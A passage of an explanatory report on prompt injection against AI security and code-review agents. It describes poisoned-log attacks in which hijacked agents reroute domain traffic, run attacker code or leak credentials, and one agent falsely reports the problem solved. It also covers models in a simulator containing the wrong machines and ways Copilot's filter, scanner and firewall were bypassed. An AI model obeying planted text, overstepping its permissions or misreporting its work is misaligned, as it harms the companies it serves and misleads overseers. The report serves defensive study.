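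- Cloudflare runs a firewall that blocks hostile web requests and records them. Tenet planted its text in a blocked request. When a user asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent changed the company's domain settings so that web and mail traffic would go to the attacker, and then reported the problem as solved.
- Datadog collects logs and error reports. Some customers leave a key on their public websites that lets anyone submit entries, and Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. A false alert led the agent to run the attacker's code and give away cloud credentials.
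- Sentry tracks software errors and has its own AI agent, Seer. Seer adopted a false repair from a planted error report and presented it as its own finding. A second agent, which writes code, trusted Seer and ran the attacker's program.

The Cloudflare case is the most relevant to a SOC because the firewall blocked the request, but the record of the blocked request still carried the attacker's text to the agent. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet as saying that in all three cases, an AI reads outside data that it trusts and can also act on it.

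The Sentry case shows that passing a finding through a second AI can make it look more reliable than it is. The coding agent received a conclusion from a trusted product, with no sign that an outsider had written the original report.

The number of exposed organisations is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its figures are the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). A company is exposed only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can make changes. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

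Tenet reported its findings to the three vendors in June. Tenet says the vendors fixed what they could before the talk, but their platforms can't eliminate the underlying problem. Because a logging service has to record what outsiders send, much of the remedy is left to the customer, who decides what the agent may do.

### Nine successes in ten, and none in 160

Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media reports that Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never attempted to run a planted command in LogJack. Both results can be correct because the tests measured different things.

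Shah wrote one set of texts and gave it to every model, which measures how a model responds to a range of attacks that nobody tailored to it. Tenet demonstrated how reliably one attack works after someone has found it, and a model that resists 32 other texts can still fail against such an attack almost every time.

An attacker can also find that text by trial and error. In a controlled test, Tenet had one AI session attack another. The attacking session revised its text after each refusal, using what the refusal revealed about the wording the target would accept. The tool in *“AI Oops”* similarly tailored each diagnosis to the target, and the gap there was just as wide, with success rates of 90% for tailored text and zero for generic text.

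The two tests also define success differently. Shah's strictest measure requires the model to repeat the planted command word for word. Tenet's text imitated a finding from a security scanner, and the attack succeeded if the agent altered the domain settings. An agent that accepted the false finding and worked out its own command would count as a success for Tenet but not as a hijacking for Shah. Shah might not count the command as dangerous either, because its listed categories do not include changes to domain settings.

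Claude Code is also a complete product with its own instructions and tools, while Shah used a simple test program with a short instruction. The same model may behave differently in each. Finally, if Tenet's nine-out-of-ten result comes from only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 55% and nearly 100%.

A low rate in LogJack is still useful to someone choosing a model, because it means that low-effort, untargeted attacks will mostly fail. But it is little help in predicting whether the model would resist an attacker who has access to the same model and time to experiment. Newer models have not clearly solved the problem either. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a tailored attack on agents that check other people's code for security flaws, and the attack also worked with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

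### Attacks outside tests

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed an attack of this kind on a working SOC agent. Shah intercepted every command, and Pasquini and colleagues used isolated copies of test applications. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that all the reported Ghostjacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests. The security company LevelBlue, which had planted text in logs for SOC-style agents to read, also describes its examples as proofs of concept.

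Tests have shown for some time that security agents are vulnerable. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes how a hostile server could attack an agent that was probing it for weaknesses. The server could hide text in its replies and use the agent to gain control of the tester's own machine.

Criminals are already using parts of the technique elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint found instructions for AI agents planted on ordinary web pages, and Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also documents injections on real websites. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for such injections. The malware that Talos collected, however, contained text meant to make AI analysers return a false verdict, which does not require the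 AI to have any permissions.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A hijacked agent uses permissions it legitimately holds, so its actions may raise no alarm, and the agent in the Cloudflare demonstration told the user that the problem was solved. If the agent works under an employee's account, the records will attribute any change it makes to that employee. Brown warns in the IANS article that the company may then be unable to establish who was responsible.

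## When should a system isolate machines or lock accounts by itself?

A system should contain a suspected attack by itself when waiting is likely to do more harm than acting by mistake. Even a small chance of an attack can justify isolating an ordinary laptop, but isolating a payment server requires much stronger evidence. The system can misjudge this even if nobody has planted commands in the logs. In a simulator test in early 2026, language models with containment tools usually found the real threat but often contained something harmless as well.

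### Containment actions, from mild to severe

The table lists common containment actions, roughly from least to most disruptive. The domain controller in the last row is the server that checks sign-ins across a company's Windows network.

| Action | Who suffers from a mistake | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| End an account's open sessions | One person, who has to sign in again | Nothing to undo |
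| Block an outside domain or address | Anyone who needs that site or service | Remove the block |
| Reset a password | One person, until they set a new one | Confirm who the person is and let them back in |
| Disable an account | One person, and any program that uses the account | Re-enable the account |
| Isolate a workstation | One person, who loses nearly all network access | Release the machine, if it can still receive the command |
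| Isolate a server | Everyone who uses the service | Release the server, though lost orders or payments may not come back |
| Isolate or shut down a domain controller | Potentially the whole company | Slow, because the repair staff may be unable to sign in |

The target can matter more than the type of action. In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington gives the example of an agent that mistakes a Microsoft update server for a hostile one and blocks its address, which stops security updates across a whole company. Another agent sees a busy server, overlooks a note about planned maintenance and stops the backup program, losing data that restarting the program would not recover.

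Isolating a machine is reversible, but reversing it can be slow. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) describes some difficulties with Microsoft's EDR software. If a laptop sends all its traffic through a company VPN, isolation also cuts its connection to the security service, so a command to release it may never arrive. Mac users get no message about the isolation and see only that the network has stopped working, so the help desk may look for the wrong fault.

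Some milder measures limit the damage. Microsoft can "contain" a user by having protected machines block the account's connections while the account stays open. It can also contain a device by having other machines block communication with it. This works even if the contained device has no EDR software, but it does little for a stolen laptop with no protected machines nearby.

### Two products that act without approval

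Microsoft's automatic attack disruption combines signals from machines, accounts, mail and cloud applications into one incident. It identifies the accounts and machines that the intruder controls, then contains them. Microsoft says the system uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models. In May 2026, the company added automatic isolation of individual machines as a preview feature.

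Microsoft sets several limits on the system:

- It fully isolates only workstations, and each isolation expires after a set time.
- Security staff can undo every automatic action, for example by re-enabling an account.
- Customers can exempt particular accounts, machines and addresses, although Microsoft advises against it because exemptions weaken protection.
- It acts only when confidence is high. Microsoft claims a level of 99% or higher for containment actions, by which it means the precision of its detectors.

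At 99% precision, up to ten of every 1,000 containment actions would be mistakes. Precision does not measure how many attacks the system fails to act on, since a system can be very precise by acting only in the clearest cases. In the earlier example of 50 attacks in 10,000 alerts, a system that caught every attack could make only about one mistake per 20,000 harmless alerts and still reach 99%. The figure is also an average across customers. As trackr.live points out, Microsoft has not published overall false-positive rates, and a company with unusual but harmless activity could see more mistakes.

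Blackpoint Cyber sells security services to firms that run IT for many smaller companies. In July 2026, it released an agent that protects Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. When the agent detects a stolen account with high confidence, it suspends the account, forces a password reset and ends open sessions, much as an analyst would in the clerk's case. Blackpoint Cyber (2026) reports that this takes less than two minutes on average, with a fastest time of 21 seconds.

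The agent acts alone only on patterns such as suspicious logins and mailbox rules, and it passes less certain cases, with its reasoning, to an analyst. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking* adds that the model first ran alongside analysts until its recommendations consistently matched theirs. The company gives neither the confidence threshold nor the share of suspensions that were mistaken. Its two announcements, issued on the same day, also give different figures for the training data, with nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches in one and millions of accounts and thousands of breaches in the other.

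### How much speed is worth

Intruders often move faster than a SOC can review an alert. The average breakout time of 29 minutes is about half the time that alerts waited in Kohgadai's survey. In the fastest case CrowdStrike (2026) recorded in 2025, the intruder reached a second machine in 27 seconds. If an analyst starts work after the intruder has spread, they have to contain several machines instead of one.

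Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from the incident response company Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the 22 seconds mostly reflect preparation, not how fast a person can take over a network. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

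Other intruders act more slowly. Mandiant found that the median time an intruder stayed undetected rose from 11 to 14 days, mainly because of espionage and North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers. When an intruder has been inside for two weeks, taking another half an hour for human review usually does little extra harm. Speed matters most for ransomware and for stolen accounts that someone is already using.

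Microsoft reports that its system isolated a workstation at the direct-selling company QNET 128 seconds after the first alert. Connecting the alerts and choosing an action took 102 of those seconds, and the isolation itself took 12. The malware had not spread to other machines. But Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the malicious file at some point in the hour before that alert. Microsoft also selected the case, so it is a poor guide to the system's usual speed.

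Automatic containment can be faster than human review but contain fewer attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared the two in a simulation of a large company's network. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes and contained 17 attacks, while human review took a median of 28.7 minutes and contained 32. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day were wrong.

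### What a wrong action can cost

Isolating a machine by mistake may keep one employee from working for a morning, but an automated system can repeat the same kind of mistake across thousands of accounts. In April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's sign-in service had locked users out after falsely reporting that their passwords had leaked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that the affected accounts had unique, unused passwords, which made a real leak unlikely. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* says Microsoft attributed the alerts to an error in how it logged sign-in tokens, so the lockouts did not result from an AI misjudging the evidence.

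The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage is the best-known example of how far an error in security software can spread. CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update for its EDR software. Because the software runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed entire computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand because machines that kept crashing could not download the fix.

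That was a faulty update, not an AI decision, but an agent that isolates machines works through software with the same kind of reach. The agent's errors would also tend to occur together, since every copy of a model is likely to misread the same harmless event in the same way.

### The threshold for acting

A simple rule is to weigh the two possible errors, containing a false alarm and failing to contain a real attack. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected attack is real, *C* the cost of containing a false alarm, and *L* the loss prevented by containing a real attack.

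If the system acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it does nothing, it allows a real attack to continue with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pL*. Acting is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the system should act when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Two cases with invented figures show how much the threshold can vary:

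| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong containment (*C*) | $500 | $200,000 |
| Loss that a right one prevents (*L*) | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Threshold, *C*/(*C* + *L*) | about 1% | 40% |
| Expected cost of acting at *p* = 10% | $450 | $180,000 |
| Expected cost of doing nothing at *p* = 10% | $5,000 | $30,000 |

So the same 10% suspicion justifies isolating the laptop but not the server, even though an attack on the server would do more damage. *L* covers only the damage that containment can still prevent. If the intruder has already copied the customer database and left, isolating the server prevents little damage, so the threshold rises. If ransomware is about to run, *L* is close to the full loss.

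The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but a SOC can also ask an analyst. Suppose the analyst always judges correctly, and a quarter of the preventable loss occurs while the system waits for an answer. Acting immediately is then better than asking first only when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*/4). This threshold is about 4% for the laptop and 73% for the server. When *p* is between 40% and 73%, isolating the server is better than ignoring the alert, but asking first is better still. The threshold for acting without asking is lower if the analyst is slower or makes mistakes.

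### Where the rule breaks down

The rule treats each decision separately, which can lead to absurd results when there are many alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, 1.8% of the AWS agent's 2,700 escalations were real attacks, which is above the laptop threshold. If each escalation concerned a different laptop, isolating all 2,700 laptops would waste about $1.3 million on false alarms and prevent about $2.5 million in losses.

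Few companies would accept that trade, because *C* would not stay at $500. A company can cope with one isolated laptop, but if a whole department loses its laptops at once, its staff can't cover for each other. Staff may also start to ignore the isolations or get the feature switched off, which removes the protection against real attacks.

This helps explain why Microsoft aims for 99% precision when the laptop threshold is only 1%. The two figures measure different things, since precision is an average over all actions and the threshold is a minimum for each one. Even so, a supplier that acts for thousands of customers has good reason to be more cautious than the rule suggests, because it does not know each customer's costs and one bad detector could affect all of them.

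The costs are also hard to estimate. *Survivor* (2019), a system for recovering from intrusions, uses ratings such as "low" and "high" because its designers assume that companies lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions. If *L* for the laptop is half or double the estimate, the threshold moves only to 2% or 0.5%, and most serious suspicions are well above both. For the payment server, the same error moves the threshold to 57% or 25%, which could easily reverse the decision.

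A SOC can also decide more than once. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) adds up the harm from downtime and intrusion over many time steps. At each step, the defender can analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove malware or restore the machine to a safe state. Analysis can be the best first move because it improves the estimate of *p* before the defender does anything disruptive.

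An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for that estimate. In one ALERT-BENCH case, AIDA's Strategist classified a harmless mail program as an attack with 95% confidence. Before relying on that confidence, a SOC would have to check how often the agent is right when its confidence is 95%, ideally for each type of action.

### OpenSec: the right target and the wrong ones

*OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) is a simulator that tests whether language models choose the right targets to contain during an attack. In each episode, a second model plays the attacker. It must send a phishing message, use the stolen password, move to another machine, reach data and try to copy it out, in that order.

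The defending model has 15 steps. It can search logs and read alerts and mail, or isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. It finishes by submitting a report. Barnes scored only the actions that the model carried out, so a model got no credit for recommending the right one. Each of the four models was tested in 40 episodes.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions preceded by trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
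|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Barnes reports that all four models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, and concludes that they could detect attacks but lacked restraint. The percentages of episodes with a wrong containment make the models look less accurate than they were, because one mistake is enough for an episode to count. Across individual actions, the models made roughly four wrong containments for every ten right ones.

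Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most restrained, but mainly because it often contained nothing. It acted in 25 episodes and made at least one wrong containment in 18 of them (72%). The rate was 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2, so the models differed much less once they acted. In the other 15 episodes, Sonnet 4.5 investigated and submitted a report without containing anything. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the attacker reached the data theft stage in all 15.

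### Evidence before action

The fourth column of the table shows what Barnes calls the evidence-gated action rate, which is the share of containment actions for which the model had first retrieved trusted evidence about the target. If a model isolates a machine without first looking up a trusted record that mentions it, the action counts against the model even if the machine was compromised, because a model that guessed correctly once may guess wrong later.

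Barnes found signs of such guessing in GPT-5.2. The model repeatedly isolated the machine the intruder was expected to move to next, and it blocked harmless billing and HR sites. All the models began with nearly the same searches, whatever the incident. Barnes suggests they were following routines learned in training, although the experiment cannot establish the cause.

But looking at evidence did not reliably prevent mistakes. Barnes later extended the test to eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest evidence rate, 72.2%, yet made a wrong containment in 92.5% of episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second highest, 62.6%, and made a wrong containment in 97.5%. The evidence rate measures whether a model retrieved a relevant record, which the model can still misread. A SOC could use this measure to catch unsupported actions, but not to prove that an action is sound.

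### What OpenSec leaves out

OpenSec gives one point for a correct containment and deducts half a point for a wrong one, whether the mistake affects a spare laptop or the payroll server. On those figures alone, the threshold rule would favour acting at any probability above one in three. A company would want a far lower threshold for the spare laptop and perhaps a higher one for the payroll server. Some of the "wrong" actions might also be sensible precautions, such as isolating a machine that the intruder is about to reach.

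The score does not penalize missed containment. Barnes chose this to expose models' tendency to act too much, but this means the score cannot show whether a cautious model did more harm by waiting. There is also no human baseline. Analysts under the same time limit might isolate harmless machines too, so we cannot tell whether 45% is worse than current practice.

Every episode includes a real attack, so the test measures whether a model contains the right targets, not whether it leaves harmless activity alone. With only 40 episodes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2. These ranges may be too narrow, because the paper mentions both 20 and 40 standard scenarios, so some models may have run the same ones twice.

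The models ran at default settings. According to the notes on the OpenSec (2026) leaderboard, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 used no extended reasoning, and each reply was limited to 600 tokens (about 450 words). Models from late 2026 with larger reasoning budgets could do considerably better. The results are good evidence that a model can find an intruder and still act on the wrong machines, but they don't provide an error rate for current products.

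### A guarantee for the most critical systems

One response is to forbid certain actions regardless of what the agent concludes. Addington proposed a system called Agent-Lock that does this, at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The agent can only propose an action, in a fixed format that names the target and the evidence. An ordinary program then checks the proposal against lists of machines, users and approved maintenance, and allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person.

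The central rule concerns "Tier 0" systems, such as domain controllers, on which the rest of the network depends. The program blocks every disruptive action against them. Addington argues that, under three assumptions, an attacker who manipulates one log record can never cause the agent to disrupt a Tier 0 system:

1. The list of Tier 0 systems is correct, and the program treats any unlisted machine as Tier 0.
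2. Each permitted action does exactly what the program expects, with no side effects.
3. The attacker can manipulate at most one log record per decision, and can't alter the list or the program.

A false log record may change what the agent proposes, but the program decides by looking up the target in a list that the log can't change. The proof therefore doesn't need to limit the attacker to manipulating one record, as long as the list stays correct.

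Keeping the list correct is harder. Agent-Lock copies it from the company's inventory once an hour and stores the results for up to another hour. If a company gives an ordinary server a critical role, the old label could remain in use for nearly two hours. Treating unlisted machines as critical protects important machines that are missing from the list, but it also prevents the agent from isolating a laptop that an intruder connects to the network.

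The second assumption is even weaker. Addington's list of disruptive actions for the guarantee leaves out blocking a network address. Yet Addington warns elsewhere that an agent could make a network unusable by blocking its DNS server, which translates site names into addresses. A separate rule is meant to stop actions that would cut off monitoring or sign-in, but it relies on an accurate map of system dependencies. The sample code covers even less than the proof. It protects Tier 0 systems only from isolation and shutdown, so it would let the agent revoke a critical account or change access rules.

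Addington tested the system on 50 synthetic cases. In cases with planted text or false evidence against internal machines, it cut the share of runs in which a GPT-4-based agent took harmful or incorrect actions from 22% to zero. The share of real threats the agent handled correctly fell only from 98% to 94%. When Addington switched off the check on where evidence came from, eight of the ten planted texts succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower rate for the agent with no protection at all.

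Even a perfect guarantee would protect critical systems from the agent but not from intruders. Microsoft reports that in more than 78% of attacks directed by a person, the intruder compromises a high-value system such as a domain controller. A strict ban would stop the agent from acting where a serious intrusion is most dangerous. Both *C* and *L* are very large for such systems, so the threshold rule doesn't always support a ban.

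Lowering *C* may work better. For domain controllers and other critical servers, Microsoft offers partial containment, which blocks the intruder's activity while the server keeps running. According to trackr.live, it closes particular ports and directions of traffic. The company can then accept a lower threshold, because a mistake no longer stops everyone from signing in. Partial containment depends on knowing which connections each server needs, and a wrong block could still interrupt some of them.

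Neither measure prevents an agent from isolating hundreds of ordinary laptops by mistake. To limit such errors, Agent-Lock sends the decision to a person after the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in a minute. This could stop a repeated error early, but it would slow the response to ransomware that spreads to dozens of machines at once. Addington's tests did not cover sequences of actions, so they provide no evidence on where to set the limit.

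## What access do AI code reviewers need, and what has gone wrong?

An AI code reviewer needs to read a proposed change and the code around it, and to post its findings. Several widely used reviewers had far more access, including keys to other customers' code. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger could obtain such keys by submitting a code change or a bug report. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the AI coding tool Cline with a stolen key, which they had probably taken through the project's own AI bot.

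### From a proposed change to a comment

Most software projects keep their code in a repository, often on GitHub, Microsoft's code hosting service. A developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which contains the changed lines, a title and a description. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open one. They can also open an issue, which is a bug report or a request.

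A typical AI security review has four steps:

1. Someone opens or updates a pull request, which starts the reviewer automatically.
2. The system collects the changed lines, the title, the description and often other files from the repository. It may also run ordinary code-checking programs.
3. A language model looks for security flaws and writes up what it finds.
4. The system posts a comment. Some reviewers can also block the change or write a patch.

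The other files matter because a flaw may not be visible in the changed lines. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that let users supply an identifier. Existing code used that identifier to look up saved data without checking which project the data belonged to, so a user could reach another project's data. A reviewer that saw only the change could not have confirmed this flaw.

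### Where the secrets are

Some reviewers run on the vendor's servers, and the vendor holds a key that opens all its customers' repositories. Others run in the project's own build system, such as GitHub Actions, which runs scripts called workflows when a chosen event occurs. These reviewers usually have a key to a paid AI account and a token for posting on GitHub. Other workflows in the same project may hold publishing keys, which can release a new version of the software to everyone who uses it. Reviewers don't need publishing keys, but they may share storage with the workflows that do.

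The text of a stranger's pull request can carry indirect prompt injection, and the code can attack any program that runs it. Chen and colleagues treat everything in the proposal as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests, because the submitter can falsely write in a comment that a security check exists elsewhere.

By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows started by an outsider's pull request. But some projects choose a trigger that supplies the secrets, as Guan (2026) notes in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*. Attackers look for such projects. In March, a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026) carried a warning about a bot that was exploiting such workflows, among others.

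Attackers also use this route without AI. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments posted to 61 public repositories, most within 43 minutes on 1 September. The posts targeted workflows that paste such text directly into a command. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases.

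### How accurate are the reviews?

*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) describes an early test of GitHub's AI reviewer on code with known flaws. The reviewer often missed serious flaws, such as those that let a visitor send commands to a database, and mostly commented on style and typos.

More recent reviewers are better at blocking bad changes than at explaining what is wrong with them. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, on 12 pull requests from real projects that contained previously undisclosed flaws. Each system blocked ten. PRGuard gave the right reason, with evidence from the code, for all ten, but CodeRabbit did so for only four.

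In the user-supplied identifier case, for example, a reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the real flaw in place. A test that counted only blocked changes would have scored the review as a success.

The 12 cases favour PRGuard because it had already found the flaws in them. The sample is also small, so CodeRabbit's true rate of correct explanations on similar cases could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. But in a larger comparison of 31 other flawed pull requests, PRGuard identified 1.38 times as many of the flaws as CodeRabbit, although the two systems blocked nearly the same number of requests. The gap was widest for missing checks, such as confirming who owns a file. Each system blocked 9 of the 14 changes with this kind of flaw, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the flaws.

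The 12 real cases include no harmless changes, so they can't show how often either system raises a false alarm. That rate matters as much here as in alert triage, because most proposed changes are presumably harmless. CodeRabbit's wrong explanations may have described real but less serious problems, so they aren't necessarily false alarms.

Chen and colleagues scored the verdict, the diagnosis and the evidence, but not whether a suggested patch would work. A patch for the wrong problem leaves the flaw unfixed, so the share of patches that work is unlikely to be much higher than the share of correct diagnoses.

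### CodeRabbit: one key for every customer

In January 2025, a researcher at Kudelski Security gained control of a CodeRabbit server with a single pull request. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) explains that the product ran dozens of ordinary code checkers alongside its language model. One of them, Rubocop, accepts a settings file from the repository under review, and that file can make Rubocop run additional code. Amiet included such a file in the pull request, and CodeRabbit's server ran the code.

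The language model worked as intended in this attack, which did not involve prompt injection. CodeRabbit posted a comment warning that the pull request contained a critical security risk, but its own server was running the code.

The submitted code could read the server's secrets, including keys to AI services, a database password and the private key that identified CodeRabbit to GitHub. With that private key, an outsider could have read customers' private code, changed it, or replaced the files that those customers' users download. The outsider could not have edited customers' workflows directly, because CodeRabbit lacked that permission.

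Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at one million. That figure comes from CodeRabbit's website and likely includes repositories on services other than GitHub, so the GitHub key alone probably gave access to fewer. The product had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub, each covering at least one repository.

In this proof of concept, Amiet tried the key on only a couple of installations to confirm that it worked. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reports no evidence of other unauthorised access. The company disabled Rubocop within an hour of confirming the flaw, replaced its keys within three hours and moved Rubocop into an isolated environment within 12 hours. It already isolated such tools, and Rubocop was the only service it found running outside isolation. It has since added automatic checks to prevent a repeat.

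These changes make the key harder to steal but don't reduce what it can do. When Amiet published the account in August 2025, CodeRabbit still had permission to change customers' code, which a reviewer that only posts comments does not need.

Amiet (2026) found a similar weakness in another reviewer, Qodo Merge. *How We Exploited Qodo* describes obtaining a key that gave full control of the vendor's cloud account and running code on its production server. Here too, an attacker could have gained write access to customers' repositories.

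### Three agents that gave away their own keys

In three proof-of-concept demonstrations, Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University used planted text to extract secrets from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic's agent reviews code for security flaws, and the other two do more general work on issues and code.

| Agent | Where the outsider's text went | Secrets exposed | What the company changed |
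|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | An issue and its comments | A Gemini key | Added instructions to the model |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

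The first two agents revealed the secrets in comments, which the outsider could read. So even permission to comment can be enough to leak a key if the agent has access to one. A thief could run up charges with the keys to AI accounts, while the damage from a GitHub token depends on the permissions the project gave it.

GitHub's agent had three extra protections, and Guan got past each of them. A filter removed secrets from the process that ran commands, but other processes on the same machine still held them. A scanner checked the agent's output for secrets, but detected them only in their usual format. A firewall blocked most outside addresses but allowed GitHub itself, where the agent published its work and the outsider could read it.

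The fixes for the other two agents were also narrow. Guan points out that a different command can retrieve the same information as the one Anthropic blocked. The method could plausibly still work on Anthropic's updated version, but Guan did not test it with a full attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google's agent kept the same tools after the company added its instructions.

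### Cline: an issue bot and a stolen publishing key

The Cline case went beyond a demonstration. On 21 December 2025, the project's developers added an AI agent to sort new issues. The agent could run commands, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When Khan (2026) tested a copy of the set-up in *Clinejection*, the model followed a planted instruction in every attempt.

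The bot could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code, and the only secret directly in its reach was a key to an AI account. However, it could also write to the build cache, a store of downloaded components that makes later builds faster, because GitHub let every workflow on the project's main branch write to the same cache. An outsider who controlled the bot could therefore leave altered components there, and the nightly release workflow would load them while it had access to the publishing keys.

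The keys Cline used to publish nightly test versions could also publish its regular releases. Two of the three software marketplaces tied each key to the publisher instead of to one product, and on the third, npm, Cline used the same package for nightly and regular releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After getting no substantive reply, Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* says the company removed the bot within 30 minutes and started replacing its keys. But the company deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. It checked its work on a management page that showed no active keys, but that page did not list the exposed one.

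On 17 February, someone used the key to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The version stayed up for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, although a download does not always mean a separate machine.

The harm was small compared with what the key allowed. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the rest of the package was unchanged. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who rated the overall impact as low. But the attacker could just as easily have installed a program that stole passwords.

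The key was definitely stolen, but how the thief got it is uncertain. Khan calls the issue bot the most obvious way in but does not claim proof. He also found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly builds from 31 January to 3 February, which suggests that someone had tampered with the cache before the details became public. If so, the thief did not learn the method from the published details. Publication also prompted Cline to attempt a repair, which would have worked if Cline had deleted the right key.

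Cline removed its AI sorting workflows and said that any future ones would have read-only access and be unable to run commands. It stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing keys. It also replaced its permanent npm key with credentials that GitHub issues for each release, and it now tests that an old key has stopped working.

Nine months later, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a similar weakness in the bot OpenAI used to label issues. Worty and Madder planted text in an issue, escaped the bot's isolated environment, altered the cache and gained control over what OpenAI could publish as its official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month. They work for Depi, which sells a tool for finding such weaknesses, and they published with OpenAI's agreement. This was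 a proof of concept, but it shows that isolating the agent isn't sufficient if an attacker can escape the isolation and the release process relies on the same cache.

### The complaint about missing advisories

Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan's team for its reports, but none published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue that companies use to track known flaws. Guan objected in an interview with The Register. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan knew of users who had pinned their set-up to a vulnerable version, meaning it would not update automatically, and who might never learn of the problem. Developers often pin a version to avoid installing a tampered update, as Khan advised Cline's users to do, but pinning also stops them from getting security fixes they haven't heard about.

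None of the three companies answered The Register's questions. Their replies to Guan suggest that they saw the problem as a design limitation. Anthropic said its reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and it now tells users in its documentation to run the reviewer only on trusted pull requests. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue without significant risk. After Guan supplied more evidence, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the exposure an architectural limitation.

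That view has some merit, since an advisory usually tells users which version fixes a flaw, and no update to these agents fully removed the weakness. However, Anthropic had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and changed its software in response. An advisory could at least have told existing users, who had little reason to reread the documentation, to update and to stop running the reviewer on strangers' proposals.

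Practice has since changed in at least one case. In August 2026, researchers presented further flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that all three companies released fixes or other protections and that Anthropic assigned a CVE number.

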